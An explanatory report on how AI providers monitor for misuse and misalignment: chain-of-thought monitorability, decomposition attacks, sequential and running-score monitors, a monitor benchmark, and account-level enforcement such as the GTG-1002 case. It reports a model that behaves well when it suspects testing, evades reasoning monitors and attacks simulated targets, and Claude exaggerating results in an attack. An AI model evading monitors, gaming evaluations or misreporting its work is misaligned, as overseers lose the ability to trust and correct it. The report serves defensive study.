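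A different objection to the tests of actions is that Astra may behave well because it suspects it is being tested. Apollo Research, an organisation that checks models for deception, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo therefore doesn't regard the low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. In one exercise, the UK institute found that Astra attacked simulated outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

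Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired around the start of October 2026, wrote in an open letter that laboratories should not go ahead with developments that further reduce monitorability while they rely on it for safety. OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information, but they dispute its account and believe they were fired for their safety work. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company denies that their safety work was the reason but agrees that preserving monitorability needs an industry-wide commitment.

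The two sides therefore disagree more about how much monitorability a laboratory may give up than about whether it matters. At Astra's launch, Pachocki promised to "withhold scaling" if monitoring deteriorated beyond a certain level, according to TechRadar's *Why is there so much worry about OpenAI Astra*. The system card mentions such a limit but doesn't specify it, so outsiders can't easily check the promise. OpenAI's next model in the line, GPT-6.2 Astra, was even better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, according to a company summary quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Monitors that also had access to the model's actions still caught specific attempts at sabotage and escape.

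### Catching malicious users

OpenAI says that Astra evades monitors mostly when instructed to. This is reassuring about misalignment, since a model acting on its own may never receive such an instruction, but much less reassuring about misuse, since an attacker can write one. An attacker who has already gotten the model to help with a crime may also be able to get it to leave the crime out of its reasoning.

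However, the attacker has to give the model that instruction, and the provider can read it. In OpenAI's tests with secret side tasks, the researchers removed the instructions from the transcript before giving it to the monitor. That is the right way to imitate a model with a secret aim of its own, but it makes detection harder than it would be with a malicious user. A misuse monitor that receives the user's messages could treat an unexplained request to shorten or disguise the reasoning as suspicious. It would also flag some innocent users, since people have ordinary reasons to ask for brevity.

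When a model's reasoning becomes less informative, a monitor can still read the tool calls the model makes while breaking into a computer system. When the model answers a question from memory, the provider can judge only the request and the answer, though activation probes may provide more evidence. This will happen with more questions as models learn to do more without writing out their reasoning.

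A monitor also needs a rule for missing reasoning. If it clears every transcript that contains no sign of harm, an empty chain of thought passes automatically, even though it isn't evidence of either harm or safety. When an agent makes a long series of risky tool calls with almost no reasoning, it is safer to judge the calls as strictly as if there were no reasoning at all.

Stored reasoning can still help investigators after an attack. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety group Redwood Research, led its inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in. He wrote in a post reported by Infobae that the investigation would have been much harder without the agents' chains of thought. Those agents left long records of what they were doing, but a model like Astra may leave investigators much less to read after a future attack.

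## Can a monitor detect harm spread over many steps?

An agent's reasoning can't reveal a plan the agent never learns about. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) cites the espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025, in which the attackers split their operation into phases and smaller tasks spread over many interactions with Claude Code. Researchers call this a decomposition attack. The user divides a harmful goal into requests that each look harmless, and the harm appears only when the results are combined.

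### Why harmless-looking pieces get through

Kothamasu and colleagues wrote 253 harmful tasks for AI agents, such as stealing data or falsifying audit records, and had a language model divide each into three to nine steps. They then showed each step, without the rest of the task, to Llama Guard 4 and two similar classifiers. Each classifier labelled about 97% of the steps harmless.

Seven agents then received the tasks both whole and in pieces, with the conversation history cleared between pieces. Six of them, including agents running GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, refused 88% to 96% of the whole tasks but 6% to 17% of the divided ones. They fully completed at most 3% of the whole tasks but 43% to 68% of the divided ones.

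The researchers designed the tasks to divide cleanly, so these figures don't show how many real crimes an attacker could split up this way. The tasks also don't cover chemical or biological weapons.

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains why a more accurate classifier wouldn't solve the problem. If honest users ask for the same piece of a task as the attacker, nothing in the request distinguishes them from him. Blocking the request turns away the honest users, and allowing it may give the attacker something he needs, so the monitor has to check other requests as well.

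Several weak signs can add up to strong evidence. Suppose that one user in 10,000 is working towards a certain crime, and that such an attacker is three times as likely as anyone else to send each request in a conversation. After one request, the odds that the user is an attacker are about 3 to 10,000. After six, they are about $3^6$, or 729, to 10,000, a probability of about 7%. After nine, the probability is about 66%. This calculation overstates the evidence because it treats every request as independent, when honest projects also consist of related requests. A security audit, for example, shares many steps with a break-in.

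### Rereading the whole conversation

The most direct remedy is to give the monitor all of the user's requests so far. *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (Chen, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) introduced this approach as the sequential monitor. At each step, a language model estimates the probability that the requests up to that point serve a harmful goal, and the system halts the conversation once the estimate crosses a threshold.

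*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) summarises the main result, which comes from Chen and colleagues. They compared ten models as monitors and found that a small model could beat reasoning models at a fraction of the cost if its prompt was carefully written and either included worked examples or asked the model to reason first. They also found that monitors were worse at recognising the harm when unrelated, harmless requests came between the harmful ones.

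Rereading can take a lot of computation. In a conversation of 30 equally long messages, a monitor that reads each message once reads 30 messages. One that rereads the whole conversation after every message reads $1 + 2 + \dots + 30 = 465$, or about 15 times as many. A provider can probably avoid much of the extra computation by storing and reusing the monitor's earlier work, as Anthropic does with its exchange classifier.

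*THRD* (2026) describes a monitor that looks for escalation across the sequence of turns and evaluates each answer after the user has received it. A worrying answer raises the risk score for the next turn. This avoids delaying every answer for a check, but the user keeps the worrying answer.

All these monitors need a shared history, and *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) points out that they don't have one when an attacker uses separate sessions.

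### Keeping a running score

A monitor can also carry forward a single number. *SafeDream* (2026) uses CUSUM, a statistical method from 1954 for detecting a change in a series of noisy measurements. A classifier gives turn $t$ a risk score $r_t$ between 0 and 1, and the system updates a running total, $G_t$:

$$G_t = \max(0,\; G_{t-1} + \Lambda_t - \kappa), \qquad \Lambda_t = \ln\frac{r_t}{1-r_t}$$

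Here $\Lambda_t$ is the risk score expressed as log-odds, and $\kappa$ is the average log-odds in harmless conversations. The total starts at zero and triggers an alarm when it reaches a threshold $A$.

Suppose $\kappa$ is −3, which corresponds to a risk score of about 5%, and $A$ is 4. If every turn of an attack scores 12%, or log-odds of about −2, each turn adds about 1 to the total and the alarm sounds on the fourth turn, even though no single turn comes close to looking harmful. A turn that scores 2% subtracts about 0.9. Because the total can't fall below zero, a long harmless opening can't offset later suspicious turns.

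*Peak + Accumulation* (2026) adds together the highest risk in the conversation, how persistent the risk is and how many kinds of risk appear. Averaging the turns' scores wouldn't work, because an average can't exceed the highest single score, so ten turns at 12% still average 12%. The summed score caught 90.8% of 588 attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 10,066 harmless chatbot conversations. However, the method relies on matching text patterns, and the attacks came from a collection of jailbreak prompts, which often have telltale wording. It would probably catch a smaller share of attacks made of ordinary requests.

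A more basic weakness of a running score is that it doesn't rise, on average, if each piece looks exactly like an ordinary request, however many pieces there are. A monitor that rereads the conversation might still notice that a staff address list, a new email account and a message about passwords belong together.

### Judging what the agent does

Chen and colleagues designed a monitor that reads what the user sends. Pramod and colleagues argue that a monitor should judge the agent's actions, because a harmful goal causes harm only when the agent carries it out.

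An action-framed monitor rates what the agent is doing. It may read the entire conversation, but it uses the user's messages and the tool results only as context. A content-framed monitor rates the material itself. The prompts for the two can be very similar. A content-framed monitor can be told to rate how malicious the overall intention of the tasks is on a scale from 1 to 10, and an action-framed monitor to rate the agent's current action in the same way.

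The three Oxford researchers released a benchmark in October 2026 to compare these designs. It contains about 6,200 conversations between a user, an agent and its tools. They started with 582 harmful and 583 harmless sequences of requests from Chen and colleagues' dataset, DecomposedHarm, and used Google's Gemma 4 to generate the agent's replies and simulated tool results. They then made a second version of each harmful conversation with harmless requests mixed in.

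Another 2,828 conversations involve prompt injection through a tool result, such as an email. In the remaining 1,644, the agent goes along with a harmful project for a while and then refuses. The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations. Fourteen were prompts for general models, and the other three used two guard models, one of which they ran with two different policies.

### When is a flag too early or too late?

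Most tests of monitors measure whether a monitor flags a harmful conversation at any point. Chen and colleagues required the flag to come no later than the request that made the goal achievable, but they gave full credit for a flag on the first request.

In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) showed that a monitor can detect harm well but time its flags badly. They tested monitors on 9,429 records of coding agents, some of which misbehaved. A guardrail with 847 text-matching rules caught 86% of the runs with misbehavior, but its flags were no better timed than random ones.

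Pramod and colleagues give each harmful conversation a harm window. It opens at the agent's first commitment to any harmful action, $E$. It closes at $O_{\text{exec}}$, the tool call with which the agent starts to carry out the attacker's final goal. The first flag is the first message whose suspicion score, $\sigma_t$, reaches the threshold $\theta$:

$$t^*(\theta) = \min\{t : \sigma_t \ge \theta\}$$

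For each harmful conversation, the interval metric gives a monitor 1 point if its first flag, $t^*$, falls inside the window $E \le t^* \le O_{\text{exec}}$, and 0 otherwise. The average is the share of harmful conversations first flagged inside the window.

In one 72-message conversation in the benchmark, the user leads an agent through a phishing attack on a company, with unrelated requests between the steps.

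| Message | What the agent does | A first flag here is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Says it will look up the company's employee portal | Too early |
| 14 | Drafts an email designed to obtain passwords | Too early |
| 25 | Commits to sending the email to staff | Timely: the window opens |
| 51 | Logs in to the portal as an employee | Timely |
| 67 | Says it will send the stolen financial data to the attacker | Timely |
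| 68 | Makes the tool call that sends it | Timely: the window closes |
| 71 | Reports that it has finished | Too late |

Message 14 falls outside the window because an unsent draft does no harm. This is a reasonable rule for deciding when harm begins, but a provider trying to prevent misuse would probably want to stop a phishing email at the draft stage.

The metric also gives a first flag near the end of the window the same score as an early one. A flag at message 67 scores the same as one at message 25, even though by message 67 the agent has collected employees' passwords and broken into the portal. *StepSafe* (2026), another study of timing, avoids this by measuring how far the first intervention is from the harmful step. The difference matters most in long attacks like this one, where the window spans 44 messages, compared with a median of 10 for divided requests.

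### What the Oxford tests found

The benchmark measures detection mainly by AUC, the area under the curve of recall against false-positive rate across all thresholds. AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. If two harmful conversations score 9 and 6 and two harmless ones score 7 and 2, the harmful conversation scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

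The table gives results with Gemma 4 as the monitor. Each conversation's score is the highest score any of its messages received, so AUC does not measure timing. Recall and timing are the best each monitor achieved while flagging at most 10% of harmless conversations.

| What the monitor reads and rates | AUC, divided requests | Recall, divided requests | First flag in window, divided requests | AUC, prompt injection |
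|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's current message; rates the action | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% | 0.921 |
| Whole conversation; rates the overall intention | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% | 0.521 |
| Whole conversation; rates the current action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% | 0.985 |
| Quotes that a model extracts from the conversation; rates the agent's conduct | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% | 0.990 |
| User messages and tool results, with Chen and colleagues' basic prompt; rates the intention | 0.945 | 94.4% | 13.6% | 0.511 |

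Reading the whole conversation helps detection. On all nine models that ran both monitors, the monitor that rated the conversation's overall intention had a higher AUC than the one that read only the agent's current message. Mixing in harmless requests lowered recall by no more than five percentage points.

Context probably helps guard models too. Llama Guard 4 was one of the models that labelled about 97% of Kothamasu and colleagues' isolated steps harmless. In the Oxford tests, where it received the full history and the agent's actions, it caught 83% of harmful conversations. The tasks were different, so context may not account for the whole improvement.

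The tests support Chen and colleagues' claim that small models can do this monitoring. Even a model with 2 billion parameters had an AUC of at least 0.90 when it read the whole conversation. The tests gave less support to their advice on prompts. When the prompt contained worked examples, Gemma gave the top score to so many harmless conversations that no threshold met the 10% limit. Asking for step-by-step reasoning took roughly 50 to 80 times as many output tokens but raised AUC by at most 0.036, and with Qwen3.6 it lowered AUC slightly.

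Judging actions makes the largest difference for prompt injection. Every conversation in that part of the benchmark contains a malicious instruction, but in the harmless ones the agent ignores it. A monitor that rates content detects the instruction in both cases, so its AUC is close to chance. A provider that chose its monitor only by its results on divided requests could therefore have almost no protection against injection.

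The two monitors also differed on conversations that ended in a refusal. When the agent refused at what would have been its first harmful step, the monitor that rated overall intention flagged 95% of the conversations. It gave the refusals an average score of 9.3 out of 10, apparently because it treated the agent's stated concern as confirmation of the user's intent. The monitor that rated actions gave refusals the lowest possible score but still flagged 47% of the conversations because of earlier steps. Pramod and colleagues count all these flags as false positives. That makes sense if the monitor is meant to stop the agent, but a provider looking for malicious users might still want to know what those users asked for.

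### How bad is the timing?

The best monitor in the table placed its first flag inside the window in only half of the harmful conversations. Nearly all the mistimed flags were early. When the researchers fixed the thresholds in advance, the first flag came late in at most 3% of harmful conversations.

Of 21 early flags examined, 18 were on preparation, such as drafting a phishing message or searching for a target's passwords. Two were on steps that were already harmful, so the label was late. One was not based on any harmful content. Most of these flags would be useful to a provider that wants to prevent misuse, so the interval metric makes the monitors look worse than they are.

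The monitor that rates overall intention gets a low score partly because it rates the user's messages as well as the agent's, and often flags the request just before the agent's first harmful commitment. In the phishing example, such a flag would fall on message 24, where the user asks the agent to send the email, one message before the window opens. When the researchers counted only the monitor's ratings of the agent's messages, its share of timely flags rose from 17% to 41%.

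The timing figures in the table are also optimistic, because the researchers chose the thresholds using the same conversations they tested on. They repeated the analysis with 500 random splits, setting each threshold on one part of the harmless conversations and testing on the rest. The monitor that works from extracted quotes fell to 36%. The one that rates actions using the whole conversation fell to 26%, below the 33% of the monitor that reads only the current message. So a longer history improves detection but doesn't clearly improve timing.

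### How much carries over to real traffic?

The conversations are largely synthetic, and Gemma wrote the agent's replies with access to the attacker's goal. This may make the agent's actions too easy to judge, because a real agent that hasn't inferred that goal might describe each step more innocently. Gemma's access to the goal could explain why a monitor that read one agent message at a time reached an AUC of 0.90 on attacks designed to defeat such monitors.

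Pramod and colleagues checked for this by rewriting 50 harmful conversations without telling Gemma the goal. The monitor flagged 40 of them, compared with 42 before the rewrite. But they used the monitor that also scores the user's messages, and in 34 of the 40 flagged conversations, its first flag was on one of those messages. The user's messages were identical in both versions, so the check provides little evidence about monitors that judge only the agent's actions.

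The harm windows also depend on a model's judgement, because Claude Opus 5 marked the message where each one opens in the divided-request conversations. GPT-5.6 Sol independently labelled 40 of these conversations and chose the same message in 27.

The monitors also weren't tested against a real attacker. In a small experiment, another copy of Gemma reworded conversations to hide the harm from a monitor, which worked in at most 5 of 40. But it couldn't change the agent's actions, while a real attacker can try a different plan.

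The 10% limit on false positives is a larger obstacle to using these monitors in production. A provider could wrongly flag up to 100,000 of every million harmless conversations. At the 0.05% refusal rate of Anthropic's production classifiers, it would stop 500. Sun and colleagues set much stricter limits in their own tests of defences, allowing 1% for harmless requests that resemble part of an attack and 0.5% for unrelated traffic.

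A high AUC doesn't guarantee that a monitor can meet such limits. If every harmful conversation and 5% of harmless ones receive the top score, the AUC is 0.975, but no threshold that catches anything can bring the false-positive rate below 5%. The Oxford monitors have this problem. Three main monitors running on Gemma were each tested on divided requests and on prompt injection, and in five of these six cases no usable threshold kept false positives to 2%.

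A 10% false-positive rate might be acceptable in the first stage of a cascade, but rereading every conversation after every message takes too much computation for that role. Once each turn has a risk score, keeping a running score takes much less, so a provider could use it to choose which conversations to reread in full. *SafeDream* similarly starts an additional check when the running total is just below the alarm threshold.

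## What can a provider learn from accounts and stored conversations?

A monitor that rereads a conversation loses the earlier history when the user starts a new one. To connect activity across days and accounts, a provider has to search its stored conversations, along with records of who paid for them and where the requests came from. This offline search can reveal misuse by a user whose requests each looked acceptable, and the provider can then close the account.

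### Summarising a user's history

In October 2024 Anthropic gave Claude the ability to operate a computer. A user who asks Claude to click a button on a website could be testing the site or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks. One click looks the same in both cases. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, describe the method Anthropic added to its classifiers:

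1. A language model summarises each interaction. The original can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, including images, and the summary takes a few hundred. It records what the user wanted and any effects in the real world.
2. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report breaks the activity down by type, analyses possible harms and cites typical interactions.
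3. The model also assigns the activity to a tier of harm, using definitions and examples in its prompt. The tier determines which reports go to a human.
4. A reviewer reads the report. If it seems to show a violation, the reviewer checks the cited interactions and a random sample, and Anthropic can then warn or ban the user.

Suppose a user has 300 interactions of 100,000 tokens each. These total 30 million tokens, far too many for a model to read at once, but 300 summaries of 300 tokens each total only 90,000. The random sample in the last step is a check on the model's choice of citations, which may be unrepresentative.

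The prompt lists known harms and includes an instruction to flag anything else that is plainly harmful. The system caught attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which the list didn't cover.

Anthropic's reviewers judged 96% of the first-stage summaries accurate enough to assess harm and 98% complete enough. At those rates, about 12 of the 300 summaries would be too inaccurate and 6 would omit something important. Such errors hardly matter for detecting a click farm, which repeats itself hundreds of times, but they could hide a single dangerous request. Sumers and colleagues give no recall figure for the final reports. Apart from activity by known red-teamers, the worst behaviour they had found was advertising spam, so their results provide little evidence about severe misuse.

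Clio, another Anthropic system, groups similar interactions across many users, which could help reveal an operation that no single conversation would expose. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an app studio that used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles, which sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play with a companion chatbot. The scale and similarity of the traffic were much more suspicious, although Anthropic doesn't say whether Clio detected the operation.

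### Who is behind an account?

A summary of one account's activity is misleading if the account doesn't correspond to one person. In spring 2026 a hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political organisations entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's software. The attacker rotated the keys so that the malicious requests blended in with the owners' own. In another of Anthropic's cases, an account that had helped write a grant application for research on poxviruses turned out to belong to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers.

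Investigators therefore look for accounts with something in common, such as an internet address, a payment method, a style of email address or a way of working. Any one of these can be weak evidence, since thousands of strangers may share the same commercial VPN, but a combination is stronger. The poxvirus account used a randomly generated email address, had existed only briefly, and connected through the same proxies as a group of fake accounts Anthropic had already banned.

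Banning accounts one by one does little to stop an organised group. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributes to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. The company now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation so that it can act against them together. It can also require users to verify their identity when it sees signs of resale or access from an unsupported country.

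Account evidence can justify a ban when the conversations don't. In two cases from 2026, researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins that could be made into medicines or weapons. Anthropic's biological classifier allowed most of this work because it is designed to keep novices from making known weapons. The company banned the accounts for breaking its rules on where people may use Claude.

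An API account may also serve thousands of innocent people through an app. OpenAI lets the app's developer attach a safety identifier to each end user's traffic, so that the company can restrict one person without cutting off the whole app. This depends on the developer labelling users honestly.

### GTG-1002 from first signal to response

The 2025 espionage campaign is the best-documented case of offline detection in a severe cyberattack. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group behind it GTG-1002.

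The operators told Claude they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defences. Their software gave Claude one small technical job at a time, such as scanning a network or checking a password, without revealing the overall plan.

Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025. It says that the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection, but not which monitor detected it. In its analysis of the traffic, Anthropic reports thousands of requests at the peak, arriving at several per second, which is too fast for a person. Claude also received far more data than it wrote, which suggested that it was sorting through stolen files rather than explaining things to someone. Plenty of honest businesses send automated requests at high speed, so neither sign would have been enough to identify misuse without the content of the requests.

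Over the next ten days, investigators worked out the extent of the operation and banned accounts as they found them. They also notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities. They confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Anthropic then improved its cyber classifiers and began developing a system to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

The report doesn't give a start date for the activity, so readers can't tell how long the attackers worked undetected. Some of Claude's work continued across sessions over several days, but single attacks went much faster. In one example, Claude went from scanning a target to exploring its internal systems in one to four hours, and in another it extracted and sorted a database in two to six hours, so a review the following morning would be too late to stop either.

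Closing the accounts stopped the group from using Claude through them, but it couldn't remove intruders from networks they had already entered. Anthropic found evidence that the operators had handed their network access to other teams for longer-term use. Notifying the victims may therefore have mattered more than closing the accounts.

Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic named no victims and published no technical traces, such as internet addresses, that other defenders could look for in their own records. It attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, while MITRE, a nonprofit that keeps a widely used catalogue of cyberattacks, refers more cautiously to a "likely China nexus" actor. The estimate that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work comes from Anthropic's own reading of the traffic. Anthropic also reports that Claude often exaggerated its findings and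 sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work, which makes the attack less impressive.

Anthropic also learned from the case what to look for. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, June 2026) compared GTG-1002 with other accounts the company had banned. The group received the maximum risk score of 100, but it used only 30 of the techniques in MITRE's catalogue, and several low-risk actors used more. Its software set it apart by letting Claude chain those techniques together with little supervision. Anthropic is now developing signals for this kind of behaviour, which a count of techniques would not reveal.

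### What a ban achieves

A case from May 2026 shows what can happen after the accounts are gone. It began when Anthropic's biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus in ways that could make it spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic investigated further because the application named a military research institute.

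The investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform routed its traffic through the United States and used a service with zero data retention, so the researchers' conversations weren't stored. But its developers also used Claude through other accounts without zero data retention, and in those conversations they discussed customers who were annoyed by the classifiers.

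Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and informed governments and other AI companies. The operator returned within days. Within weeks it was using consumer subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform, and its customers were still reaching Claude through partners with zero data retention. The developers also changed the platform to send sensitive biology questions to more permissive models from other companies.

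The bans delayed the operator somewhat and may have reduced the operator's access to Claude on the most sensitive questions, but they didn't stop the research. In other cases, the product no longer depends on the provider. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a phone surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, but the finished system runs on local models.

A provider can also keep a suspicious account open and watch it more closely. OpenAI sends accounts that cross a risk threshold for deeper automated review and sometimes human review, which can lead to extra monitoring. OpenAI has also widened the context its monitors use to detect cyber abuse by users it considers high risk. For Astra, it has also made its safeguards better at using evidence from multiple conversations.

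Suspicious requests are stronger grounds for suspecting a user when attackers are more common in the group being searched, so it makes sense to concentrate on these users. In the earlier example, where one user in 10,000 was an attacker, six weakly suspicious requests raised the probability that a user was an attacker to only about 7%. If one high-risk account in 100 belongs to an attacker, the same six requests raise it to about 88%. The wider search also takes less work when it covers only a few accounts.

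OpenAI gives no figures for how far back these monitors look or how much more they catch. The monitors also depend on the account having a history. An attacker who returns under a new identity, as the platform's operator did, looks like any other new customer until investigators link the new identity to the old one.

### What threat reports leave out

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, including Russian espionage, criminal extortion and weapons development. The company says it chose the most notable and novel cases and that they aren't typical. The report can't include misuse that nobody detected, so it doesn't show what share of attackers Anthropic catches. A rise in the number of cases could mean more misuse or better detection.

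Guru and colleagues' study has the same problem, though it is much larger. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers selected only accounts with enough detail to classify, so the sample leaves out some banned accounts as well as any misuse Anthropic didn't detect. The share of actors with a risk score of medium or higher rose from about 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. The researchers think attackers are moving towards riskier work, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

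Better detection could explain the whole rise. Suppose there were 1,000 low-risk and 1,000 higher-risk attackers in each half of the year. If Anthropic caught 200 low-risk and 100 higher-risk attackers in the first half, the higher-risk group would make up 33% of its cases. If it caught 200 and 250 in the second half, that share would rise to 56%, although the attackers hadn't changed. These detection rates are invented, but the published data don't rule them out.

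The same caution applies when a report shows little misuse of a model. Apart from one case in which a laboratory tried to copy a model's abilities, none of the misuse in the September report involved Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's most capable models. Strong safeguards may have driven attackers to weaker models. The report describes a bird flu researcher who had used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which had weaker safeguards. But the report would look the same if Anthropic had failed to detect misuse of Fable.

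A provider can rely less on flags by searching for activity linked to a list of organisations. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could have had military uses. Such a search can find work that no classifier flagged, but only if Anthropic can identify the institution and still has the conversations.

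### How long should a provider keep conversations?

Storing conversations for longer lets investigators connect more of them, but the provider also holds customers' confidential information for longer. Banks, hospitals and law firms may be unable to accept this, and many business customers have contracts for zero data retention. Real-time classifiers can still screen traffic under these contracts, but the provider has no stored conversations to summarise or search.

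In June 2026 Anthropic decided that this was too risky for its Mythos-class models, which include Fable 5. It began keeping prompts and answers for at least 30 days and then deleting them, unless a safety investigation or the law required keeping them longer. Consumers saw no change, because Anthropic already stored their conversations. According to *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, effective detection requires connecting activity across time and accounts. Even 30 days may be too short for a weapons project that lasts many months, because the earliest conversations will be deleted unless somebody becomes suspicious in time.

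Businesses objected to the data retention rule, and Anthropic dropped it in early September, less than three months after it took effect, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Anthropic replaced it with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the public beta that leaves conversations in the customer's own cloud. In August, OpenAI had announced Private Safety Processing, which is also meant to monitor traffic without keeping prompts and answers.

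Keeping the data with the customer makes sense when the customer is an honest company with a rogue employee or a stolen API key, but it is less reassuring when the customer is the attacker. The chikungunya platform used zero retention to hide its content, and an operator like that would have a strong motive to tamper with evidence in its own cloud. Anthropic's September threat report lists data retention among the requirements for safe access to advanced biological capabilities.

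### When another company serves the model

Many businesses reach a model through a cloud company such as Microsoft, Amazon or Google, so the laboratory that trained it may never see the traffic. On its Azure OpenAI service, for example, Microsoft runs its own classifiers on prompts and answers and looks for repeated signs of abuse. Singh, a Microsoft employee, explained in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025* (February 2025) that the service stored prompts and answers for up to 30 days and that OpenAI had no access to them.

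Customers with very sensitive data can apply for modified abuse monitoring, under which Microsoft doesn't store their conversations for human review. Microsoft warns that detection may then be less accurate.

Anthropic keeps more control over its most capable models by applying its policies for them wherever customers use them, including on other companies' clouds. The Context's *Mythos Has a Hidden Price* (2026) reports that the 30-day rule covered Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry when it began, and that Bedrock customers had to turn retention on before they could use the models.

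| Arrangement | Storage of prompts and answers | Effect on monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos-class Claude models under the June 2026 rule, including on Bedrock, Google Cloud and Foundry | At least 30 days | Anthropic can search across time and accounts |
| Claude with zero data retention | None | Real-time checks only |
| Claude with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's own cloud | Can flag misuse spread over many requests |
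| Azure OpenAI, standard terms in 2025 | Up to 30 days, at Microsoft | Microsoft can investigate, but OpenAI can't read the stored data |
| Azure OpenAI with modified abuse monitoring | None | No human review, and possibly less accurate detection |

When a model is resold, one company can also hold the conversations while another holds the account records. On Foundry, Anthropic runs the Claude models while Microsoft handles customers' identities and billing. Anthropic may notice a suspicious request but need Microsoft's help to find out who paid for it. An attacker who uses both ChatGPT and Azure OpenAI leaves some evidence with OpenAI and some with Microsoft, and neither may have enough to act on unless they share it.

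## What should a provider do with a flag, when most flags may be false?

Harmful conversations are so rare that even an accurate monitor mostly flags harmless ones. Suppose a provider handles 10 million conversations, and 1 in 100,000 is harmful, which makes 100 in total. A monitor with 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.05% flags 90 of the harmful conversations and about 5,000 of the harmless ones. (These numbers are invented, although 0.05% is also the refusal rate of Anthropic's production classifiers.) The precision, or share of flags that are right, is

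$$\frac{90}{90 + 5{,}000} \approx 1.8\%$$

Perfect recall would raise this only to about 2%. Cutting the false-positive rate by a factor of ten would raise it to 15%.

A second review can do more. If it keeps 95% of the true flags and 2% of the false ones, about 86 true flags and 100 false ones remain, so 46% of the remaining flags are true.

This result depends on the two stages making their mistakes independently. A provider would normally measure a reviewer's false-positive rate on ordinary harmless traffic, but many of the 5,000 conversations the monitor wrongly flagged will be toxicology questions or security audits, which may mislead the reviewer for the same reason they misled the monitor. If the reviewer kept 30% of them, 1,500 false flags would remain and only about 5% of the remaining flags would be right. A reviewer is therefore more useful if it has evidence the monitor lacked,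 such as the account's history.

The right response to a flag depends on how much harm a mistake would do as well as on how likely the flag is to be correct. At a precision of 1.8%, the provider flags about 56 harmless conversations for every harmful one. Briefly delaying 56 people is worthwhile if it stops one person working on a nerve agent, but closing 56 innocent users' accounts to close one guilty user's account is much harder to defend.

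### From a pause to a ban

A pause is the mildest response. When OpenAI's activation classifiers interrupt an answer and the separate check clears it, the user loses only a little time. A refusal withholds the answer, though the user can reword the request and try again. An attacker can do the same, so a provider also needs responses that apply to the account.

When an account crosses its risk thresholds, OpenAI may monitor it more closely, block a wider range of its requests, invite the user to apply for vetted access, or withdraw the most advanced biology or cyber capabilities. In more serious cases, it suspends or bans the account. It can also act on work that has legitimate uses if it sees signs of malicious intent or a pattern of escalation, such as repeated attempts to chain exploits together. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" and accepts that it will restrict some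 valuable defensive work.

Astra applies stricter refusals only to higher-risk accounts. But a security researcher whom OpenAI has wrongly rated as risky will face them repeatedly, so a mistake about an account can do more harm than a mistake about a single request.

Asking the user to confirm an action helps only against misalignment, since an attacker would confirm it. On the API, OpenAI stops the task outright, so a false alarm can end a long piece of legitimate work.

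Human review makes sense for the provider's most serious responses, but only after automatic checks have removed most of the false flags. If a reviewer needs 15 minutes per case, the 5,090 flags in the example would take almost 1,300 hours. The 186 left after the second review would take about 46 hours.

### Falling back to a weaker model

Anthropic often uses a middle option between answering and refusing. When the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 flag a request, a less capable Claude model answers it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that at the June launch this applied to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). All flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, biology and chemistry requests now go to the newer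 Opus 5, while requests for offensive cyber techniques still go to Opus 4.8.

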